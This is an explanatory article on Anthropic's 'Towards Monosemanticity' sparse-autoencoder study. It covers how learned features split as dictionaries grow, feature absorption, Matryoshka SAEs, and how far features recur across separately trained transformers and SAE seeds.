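# Feature splitting and universality in Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity"

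## The two transformers, their dictionaries and the tools for viewing them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what each part contributes. Individual neurons are the easiest parts to see, but they rarely have one clear function. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the activity of the 512 neurons in a very small language model using several thousand learned units. Many of these units have a meaning that a person can state, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The team also found that units split into more specific ones when the method is allowed to learn more of them, and that similar units appear in a second, separately trained model.

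### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words, word fragments or single characters) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. Transformers do this with attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position through a layer of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation.

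The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share, but often they share nothing. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic. One neuron in the Anthropic model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

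A likely cause is superposition. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons but needs to represent several thousand features of the text. It can give each feature its own direction in the 512-dimensional space of activations, meaning its own weighted mixture of neurons. At most 512 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so a larger set of features must overlap and interfere slightly. The interference does little harm when few features are active at once, and most features are rare. Arabic script and DNA sequences, for example, seldom appear in the same sentence. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a very small example, in which two neurons represent five concepts as the corners of a pentagon. Each neuron then takes part in several concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

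Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which prevents superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Training favours polysemantic neurons when they reduce the loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The team therefore left the transformer unchanged and looked for features in its activations after training.

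### The sparse autoencoder

Their instrument was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the 512 neuron activations on one token. The encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

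where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the $W$ are weight matrices and the $\mathbf{b}$ are constant offsets. Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one learned feature, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is that feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. Written out, the reconstruction is a sum, $\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$: a constant plus a handful of directions, each scaled by how active its feature is. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises the average, over all the activation vectors, of

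$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the L1 coefficient $\lambda$. Every decoder direction must have length one. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

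The L1 penalty is an imperfect proxy for the number of active features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that it pushes every positive activation towards zero, including those the reconstruction needs. They trained their SAEs at OpenAI without the penalty, keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token.

Thousands of feature activations can be recovered from 512 numbers only because the activations are sparse. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms but chose the SAE, partly because it copes easily with billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the transformer itself cannot recover. An SAE has much the same architecture as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the transformer is.

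### The models and the runs

The two transformers, A and B, each have one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons. The team trained both on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, with identical settings except for the seed, the random number that determines the initial weights. Most of the paper is about A, with B included for comparison.

A one-layer transformer takes little compute to train, and its features' effects are easy to calculate. Only the step that produces the logits follows the MLP, so each feature raises or lowers the logits almost linearly. Bricken and colleagues concede that using a single layer makes their results less likely to carry over to deeper models, though they cite work that found interpretable features in those models too.

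To train its SAEs, "Towards Monosemanticity" ran the transformers over 40 million passages and took 250 activation vectors from each passage. Training used just over 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors, each only once. The dictionaries range from 512 learned features, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072, which is 256 times as many. Each matched pair of dictionaries for A and B was trained with the same settings but on different tokens.

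A label such as A/1/2357 gives the transformer, the SAE run and the feature's number within that run. A/neurons/32 is an ordinary neuron. Runs A/0 to A/5 use the same L1 coefficient and increase in size, from 512 features in A/0 to 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2 and 131,072 in A/5. The paper's detailed analyses mostly use A/1. During training the team periodically reset features that had stopped firing, but 168 of A/1's 4,096 features still never fired on 100 million test tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The analyses exclude both groups, leaving 3,636 features.

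### Loss recovered

How much of the MLP's work does a dictionary capture? The team replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the transformer predicted text. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark for SAEs, writes the resulting score as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. A/1 scores 79%, so substituting its reconstruction does 21% of the damage that deleting the MLP would do. A/5 scores 94.5%.

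Both figures overstate the quality of the dictionaries. A model with its MLP zeroed is a very poor baseline, and the paper's appendix calls the percentage an overestimate, adding that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP can reach similarly high values. The largest SAE trained by Gao and colleagues, with 16 million features, recovers 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4 by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. That SAE reconstructs the residual stream, which carries all of a deep model's information from layer to layer. Zeroing the residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one MLP, so the measure probably overstates the quality of A/1 by less.

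The score also doesn't measure whether the features make sense. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a direction for every possible input, and it would explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some experimental support for this worry. It compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near random starting values. The trained ones reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting a known concept with a single feature in only 21, and at editing the model's behaviour in only 20. With three seeds per comparison, the tests could easily miss a real difference, but random directions evidently achieve a good part of what trained ones do.

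### The feature browser

Anthropic published an online browser with a page for every feature in 90 dictionaries, which helps readers judge whether the features mean anything. The page for A/1/3450, for example, shows short snippets of text, each a token with four neighbours on either side, grouped by how strongly the feature fires. An orange background marks activation. The snippets where the feature fires most strongly are in Arabic, Farsi and other languages that use Arabic script.

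The page also gives the feature's logit weights, which show which next tokens it makes more or less likely. These come from multiplying the decoder direction by the transformer's output weights. For A/1/3450, most tokens have weights near zero, but a small group with large positive weights consists of Arabic characters and fragments of them. Training the SAE used no information about outputs, so these weights are independent evidence that the feature represents Arabic script. Coloured underlines show a third kind of evidence, from ablation, in which the team subtracted the feature from the activations, ran the rest of the model and recorded which predictions changed. Blue underlines mark tokens the feature had helped the model predict, and red underlines mark tokens it had made harder to predict. Removing A/1/3450 makes the model worse at predicting Arabic script and slightly better at predicting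 a full stop.

The panels are more useful when read together. Astral Codex Ten describes the page of a feature whose top examples are all uses of the word "God". The tokens that the feature makes more likely include "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla", but nothing in the top examples suggests "-zilla".

For A/1/3450, the researchers also scored tokens automatically for Arabic script. They found that Arabic-script tokens make up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 25% where the feature barely fires and 98% where its activation is above 5. The weak activations remain hard to interpret, possibly because the learned direction lies at a slight angle to a cleaner one. No neuron matches the feature. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

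The feature also misses some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-". A second tool, which lists every feature active on each token in 25 sample texts, shows that other features are active in these gaps. A/1/3134 is active on the missed prefixes, and A/1/3399 covers the first half of characters that the tokeniser splits in two.

### What looking at examples can establish

Top examples have misled researchers before. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose strongest examples seemed to be about song titles in one dataset but had nothing to do with them in another. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons, and an SAE's features are directions of that kind. The browser's snippets all come from the Pile, so they can't show whether a feature's strongest examples would look different in another dataset.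 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also describes such examples as correlational, since they show what accompanies an activation but not what causes it.

Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole activation range to avoid the most common error, which is to judge a neuron interpretable because its strongest activations look coherent, even though its weaker ones are muddled. A single author then rated 412 activation slices from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. On a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature slice scored 12.

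As a control, the team shuffled the weights of transformer A, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Anthropic's Claude then wrote descriptions of the features and predicted activations from them. Its median score was higher for the shuffled model than for A/1, though human ratings still favoured A/1. Many of the shuffled model's features fire on only one token, which makes them trivial to describe. A feature can therefore be easy to name even if it reflects only the input text, so the logit weights and ablations matter more than the snippets.

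Examples also cannot show where a feature fails to fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling a feature's examples, then checked whether the feature fired on them. They used a million-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. That 82 is only about 6%, but the researchers had already filtered out nearly four-fifths of their sample, mostly features that were rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. A description can also score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" earns a high automated score.

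### The map

The third tool is a two-dimensional map of decoder directions, in which each feature is a dot. *Towards Monosemanticity* includes two of these maps. The interactive one near the beginning shows the 4,608 features in A/0 and A/1. The one in the discussion of feature splitting adds A/2, for a total of 20,992 features. Both show tight clusters, including one for Arabic script and one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

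The maps were made with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Here it compared directions by angle and considered 15 neighbours for each. UMAP preserves long distances poorly. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, says it may be the wrong choice for anyone mainly interested in global structure, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters need not match the original space. A gap between two clusters on Anthropic's map is therefore weak evidence that they are far apart in the original space.

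UMAP can distort the closeness even of features that are each other's nearest neighbours in the full space, as *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found for two "music album" features. The map is good for finding candidates, but the angle between two features' decoder directions, which can be computed from the dictionary, shows whether they are really close. That angle compares what the features add to the reconstruction, not whether they fire on the same text.

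### Later browsers

Other researchers soon copied Anthropic's feature pages. Callum McDougall reproduced them in an open-source tool, SAE Vis, and *SAEDashboard* adapted that code to make pages in bulk. Neuronpedia, a public site, now hosts many of these pages. By late 2026 it offered a search over 50 million features and other vectors, from models including GPT-2 small, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. The pages still show a feature's top examples alongside the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Neuronpedia added a box where visitors can type their own text and see whether the feature fires, because the strongest examples can be misleading, as the site's launch post, *announcing neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, explains.

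## How features split as the dictionary grows

Larger dictionaries have more features in the base64 cluster on Anthropic's map. A/0, with 512 features, has one feature for base64 text, A/1 has three, and A/2 has many more. Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" when several narrower features in a larger dictionary together cover roughly the same text as one broad feature in a smaller dictionary.

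### Three features for base64

Base64 text consists of letters, digits and the symbols "+" and "/". Feature A/0/45 seems to fire on every token of such text. In the larger dictionary, A/1, feature A/1/2357 fires mainly on the letters and A/1/2364 on the digits, while A/1/1544 seemed at first to fire without a pattern.

The letter and digit features promote much the same base64 tokens, but A/1/2364 gives digits far lower logit weights. The likely cause is the tokeniser, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. It splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", not "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". If a token is a single digit, the next token is therefore not another digit, since the tokeniser would have joined the two. This lets a model that treats lone digits separately predict the next token slightly better, even though encoded data is often close to random and a digit should reveal nothing about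 the character after it.

A/1/1544 responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row, and this gave the researchers a clue to what the feature detects. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so ordinary text leaves recognisable patterns in the encoded string. When the researchers decoded the strings on which each feature fires most strongly, those for A/1/1544 contained stretches of ASCII text (plain letters, digits and punctuation), while none of those for the other two features did. They had not expected the model to distinguish kinds of base64, so the larger dictionary revealed a distinction they would not have looked for. The comparison covers only the strongest examples, so it does not show what A/1/1544 responds to when it fires weakly.

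### "The" in mathematical prose

A/0/341 fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical writing. It also fires on words such as "this" and "special", which likewise come before nouns, so it predicts a mathematical noun phrase as much as it detects a word. A/2 has narrower versions for particular subjects, and they promote different nouns:

| Feature | Kind of text | Some of the words it promotes |
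|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

These differences in logit weights are good evidence that the narrower features are not just arbitrary divisions of a broad one. Splitting is extensive enough that A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in its own context.

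To trace such families across dictionaries, the team used a measure called masked cosine similarity. Let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be the activations of two features, and let $T_i$ and $T_j$ be the sets of tokens on which each one fires. The measure is

$$s(i,j) = \max\big(\cos_{T_i}(f_i, f_j),\ \cos_{T_j}(f_i, f_j)\big)$$

where $\cos_T$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations, using only the tokens in $T$. Suppose a broad feature fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow feature fires at strength 1 on ten of them. Over the broad feature's tokens the similarity is only 0.32, but over the narrow feature's tokens it is 1. Taking the larger value lets a narrow feature match the broad one that contains it.

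Bricken and colleagues linked two features when the measure exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to read while still showing plenty of splitting. This criterion is loose, because if both features fire at constant strength, the similarity over one feature's tokens is the square root of the share of those tokens on which the other also fires, so a 16% overlap is enough to reach 0.4. A link therefore does not prove that one feature is a special case of the other, and *Tree SAE* (2026) gives experimental evidence that pairs found this way need not be hierarchical.

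Some features in a larger dictionary link back to two or more in the smaller one, so features merge as well as split, and the resulting graph isn't a tree. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using a one-directional version of the measure and a stricter threshold of 0.6. For display, they attached each feature only to its most similar parent, which is partly why their online viewer shows neat trees.

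### Features for a single token

Small dictionaries also contain features that seem to fire on every instance of one token and nothing else. One such token is " P", a space followed by the letter P, which begins words that the tokeniser splits, such as " Pattern". A transformer can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without its MLP, so there seemed to be no reason for the MLP to represent the token.

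Splitting may explain the small dictionary's " P" feature. Larger dictionaries have many " P" features, each of which fires in a different context and has a different effect on the next token. On this account, the MLP distinguishes these contexts, but the small dictionary has too little room to separate them. The team found the narrower features by hand, not with masked cosine similarity. A single-token feature alone is weak evidence that narrower features exist, because the SAE trained on the shuffled transformer also produced many single-token features.

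Small dictionaries can also mislead through what *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls hedging. An SAE that learns fewer features than the data contains can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together, and this merging gets stronger as the dictionary gets smaller. A broad feature in a small dictionary may therefore be a blend of several features rather than a concept the model uses.

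### New information or a finer description

The examples so far come from a tiny transformer. In May 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found that a larger SAE had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. A larger dictionary may therefore add information as well as splitting the features of a smaller one.

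Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features between SAEs, a method they call SAE stitching. They take one feature from a larger SAE and add its contribution to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the feature carries information the smaller SAE lacks. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction counts it twice. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

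The researchers found both kinds of feature. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE has a feature for the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the 768-feature SAE points in a similar direction. On text where the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one. On average, the smaller SAE's error also rose more than the larger SAE's on text where these features were active.

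Features that duplicated existing information could still be useful as replacements. The researchers linked features with similar decoder directions, then replaced each linked group in the smaller SAE with its counterparts from the larger one. They added the new features first and then swapped the groups, moving step by step from 768 features to 12,288. Both operations improved reconstruction on average. Adding features raised the number of features active on each token, while swapping lowered it, because the larger SAE describes the same content with fewer active features.

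Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used a rule of thumb. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. The GPT-2 threshold has some support, because features below it tended to reduce the error when added individually. When decoder similarity was above 0.5, it also closely tracked the similarity of activations. The Gemma threshold is below that range. The number of features counted as new depends on the threshold, but the existence of both kinds does not, because each added feature's effect on the error can be measured without a threshold.

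### Splitting a feature into parts

Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller ones, as in Anthropic's graph. Leask and colleagues suspected that these larger-SAE features were combinations of the smaller SAEs' features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two active features. An SAE with nine features can give every combination its own feature and describe the blue square with one. The larger SAE's description is sparser, but "blue square" is not a more basic unit than "blue" or "square".

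To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It was trained to rebuild each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four at a time. The parts for the "Einstein" feature include scientists, Germany and famous people, but also words that begin with a capital E. Those for a rugby feature include sports, references to Ireland and words that begin with R.

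The parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein that no combination of general parts captures. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick the matching feature from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options came from random features, so the result shows that the parts usually indicate the right subject but not that they fully describe the feature.

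Using one SAE to judge another is also circular, because a meta-SAE is itself trained to produce sparse descriptions and may introduce distortions of its own. Leask and colleagues found, however, that the meta-SAE's parts closely resemble features of a similarly sized SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the parts with those features and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The parts are therefore not just artefacts of the meta-SAE, although agreement between two SAEs cannot establish that GPT-2 computes with them. The study covered only two language models and no SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

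### Small networks with a known answer

Nobody knows how many features a language model has. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, avoided this difficulty by using a task simple enough to limit the number of meaningful features. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity problems, where the answer to each is whether four particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They then trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the number of neurons and varied the L1 coefficient.

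Instead of counting every learned feature equally, they computed an effective number,

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all activation. Ten equally active features give $F = 10$, and features that hardly ever fire add almost nothing. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing across every size they tried, which they attribute to the SAE cutting single features into spurious pieces. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

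So endless splitting is avoidable, at least in a small network with a suitable penalty. The coefficient of 0.1 doesn't carry over to language models, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Rare features barely affect $F$, so they could keep splitting while it stays stable, and most of the narrow features in Anthropic's larger dictionaries are rare.

A stable result also doesn't show that the SAE has found the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data built from known features, across ten combinations of settings. Every run reconstructed the data almost perfectly, yet none recovered the full dictionary. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. These results are hard to compare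 directly with the parity result because researchers have usually built their own artificial data for each such test, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) points out.

### Feature absorption

A broad feature sometimes remains when narrower ones form. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on numerical representations of scientific abstracts and found families of features within a single dictionary, each with a frequently active parent and several rarer children. Such a parent may still be unreliable.

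Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in a 16,000-feature SAE seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words, but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fires instead. The researchers call it feature absorption when a general feature fails to fire and a more specific one fires in its place.

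They checked that the specific feature represents "starts with S" in place of the general one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best identifies words beginning with S. The "short" feature's direction is only slightly aligned with the probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for the main feature. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the main one, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's tendency to name the correct letter. Ablation had little effect when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe.

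To isolate the cause, the researchers built artificial inputs from four known features and trained an SAE with four learned ones. The SAE recovered all the true features when they fired independently. But when one could fire only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the general learned feature stopped firing in the shared cases and the specific one took on both directions. The SAE could then represent both true features with one active learned feature instead of two, without losing accuracy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both splitting and absorption mathematically from the training objective.

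Splitting without absorption can be harmless. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words beginning with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". A reader can easily find both and combine them. An absorbed feature is worse because its label looks right and its top examples don't show the cases where it fails to fire. The gaps in the Arabic-script feature A/1/3450 may also come from absorption.

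Across the Gemma SAEs, absorption became more common as dictionaries grew larger and activations sparser. It also occurred in every SAE the team tested for two other models. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the general feature does not fire at all and one specific feature has a much larger effect than any other. The measure also covers only first letters, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because by then the model has moved the letter information to a different token.

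### Matryoshka SAEs

Choosing a dictionary size thus involves a trade-off. A small dictionary misses information, while a large one tends to break up its general features or leave holes in them. Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep both levels in one SAE, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. Their largest version has 65,536 features and contains four smaller dictionaries, made up of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

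$$\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only.

The nesting works against absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes much later. If the general feature stopped firing on "short", the smallest dictionary would have no replacement for it and its error would rise. The incentive to keep the general feature firing is weaker when both features are in the smallest dictionary, so the choice of dictionary sizes affects which levels stay separate in the SAE.

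On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 features active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. It needed about one feature for each first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. Its features were also harder to decompose, as a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in their directions, compared with 55% for a standard SAE. But its reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

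Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs over other designs on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can define the relevant features in advance. *Tree SAE* describes an artificial dataset with correlations within and between levels of a hierarchy. A Matryoshka SAE could not fully recover the dataset's structure, but a different design could.

The low absorption rate on Gemma counts only cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) identifies a softer form, in which the general feature still fires, but more weakly as the specific feature fires more strongly. Matryoshka SAEs are still prone to this softer form.

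## Whether the same features recur across models and seeds

A dictionary's size partly determines which features it contains, so a learned feature reflects the SAE as well as the transformer. Bricken and colleagues searched for the same features in a second transformer to find out whether the features are more than a by-product of the method. They call the recurrence of similar features in separately trained models "universality."

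Later studies have used "universality" for different findings. It can mean that two SAEs learn the same individual features, that they learn different features spanning the same subspace, or that the features of two models share an overall geometry, in which features that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. The 2023 paper compared individual features, and evidence for a shared subspace or geometry does not establish that individual features are the same.

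### Matching features between two transformers

Transformers A and B differ only in their seed, but their decoder directions can't be compared directly, because the fifth neuron in A has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in B. The team instead represented each feature by its activations on a fixed set of text. They ran the same 40.96 million tokens through both transformers and, for each feature $i$ in A/1, found the feature in B/1 whose activations correlated best with it:

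$$r(i) = \max_j\ \text{corr}_t\big(f_i^A(t),\, f_j^B(t)\big)$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens and corr is the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when two features rise and fall in exact proportion. The four features that the paper examines in detail all have close counterparts:

| Kind of text | Feature in A/1 | Best match in B/1 | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
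| DNA sequences | A/1/2937 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | A/1/416 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

The Arabic-script feature in B/1 is slightly cleaner than the one in A/1, because more of its weak activations fall on Arabic script. The team chose these four features partly because they are easy to check, so the figure for the whole dictionary is more informative. The median A/1 feature has a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons under the same procedure. Features have a somewhat better chance of a lucky match, because each has about 4,000 possible partners and a neuron has only 512, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

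### Comparing effects on the output

Two features that fire on the same text might still push the model towards different predictions. Correlating their logit weights across the vocabulary tests this, and the agreement is much weaker than for activations. For the two Arabic-script features, the correlation is only 0.23. Both clearly promote Arabic characters, but these are a small part of the vocabulary. The other tokens dominate the correlation, and their small, scattered weights hardly agree between the models. Bricken and colleagues think these weights are interference from superposition.

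In the most extreme case, two features have activations that correlate at 0.98 but logit weights that correlate negatively. The features, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, fire mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Both strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and no other token has a high weight in both models. The remaining weights may not matter, since other parts of the model already make those tokens very unlikely.

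A better measure would count only the effects that matter on real text. Ablating every feature at every token would do this, but it would take a great deal of computation. The team used an approximation called an attribution vector, whose entry for feature $i$ at token $t$ is

$$a_i(t) = f_i(t)\; v_{i,\,\text{next}(t)}$$

where $v_{i,\,\text{next}(t)}$ is the feature's logit weight for the token that actually comes next. If the "pone" feature fires at strength 3 and its weight for the full stop is 2, the entry is 6. Its weights for tokens that never follow "pone" do not enter the calculation at all. Pairs of features with similar activations turned out to have similar attribution vectors too, so the team kept activation correlation as its main measure. Some of this agreement is automatic, because activation is one of the two factors in the product.

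### What else could produce a match

Bricken and colleagues describe their test as the most minimal version of universality, because the two transformers have the same architecture and training data. Several features in one model can also match the same feature in the other. If B/1 had a single base64 feature where A/1 has three, all three could match it, and the result would look like agreement even though only A/1's dictionary had split the feature.

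The median of 0.72 also combines two sources of disagreement. A low correlation may mean that the transformers learned different things, or that their SAEs divided the same thing differently. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to compare a second SAE trained on transformer A with the same settings, which they did not include.

A third difficulty is that some matches could come from the text alone. A feature that fires on every instance of one token, and nowhere else, will have a near-perfect counterpart in any model that reads the same tokens, even an untrained one. The SAE trained on the shuffled transformer learned many such features. It also learned others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, which the team could not interpret sensibly. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the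 text alone provides. They checked whether the features made sense but not whether they would recur in a second shuffled model, so the control doesn't show how much of the 0.72 comes from the text.

Automated descriptions had scored well on the shuffled transformer, and Heap and colleagues (2025) also found them plausible for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with GPT-2 and checked whether the features recurred when they changed the SAE's seed. A large share recurred in the trained model, but the share was far smaller in the randomly initialised model, even though many features there still had high-scoring descriptions. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal a failure that description scores miss, at least when the transformer stays the same and only the SAE changes.

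Bricken and colleagues also looked for their features in earlier research, which used other architectures and data. Anthropic had previously found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals in models with a different activation function, and A/0 has a feature for each. Other researchers had reported features for German and French text and for prime factors, which also have counterparts. The resemblance to a model trained on both images and text is looser, since the Anthropic dictionaries have features for Australia, Canada and Africa that resemble that model's "region neurons", but nothing clearly like its emotion neurons. The researchers made these comparisons by eye and did not count how many published features had no counterpart.

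### Changing only the SAE's seed

Later researchers ran the missing control on other models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same activations in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. Their feature directions lie in the same activation space, so they can be compared directly. The researchers paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

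By this definition the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unshared features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner fires on characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses features that another run would find. Dropping the one-to-one requirement barely changed the results, which suggests that the looser matching rule used in 2023 is not a serious flaw in itself.

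These percentages depend heavily on how the SAEs are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more when the SAEs trained for longer. They also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with the TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of active features on each token. The SAEs that produced A/1 and B/1 used an L1 penalty and had fairly small dictionaries.

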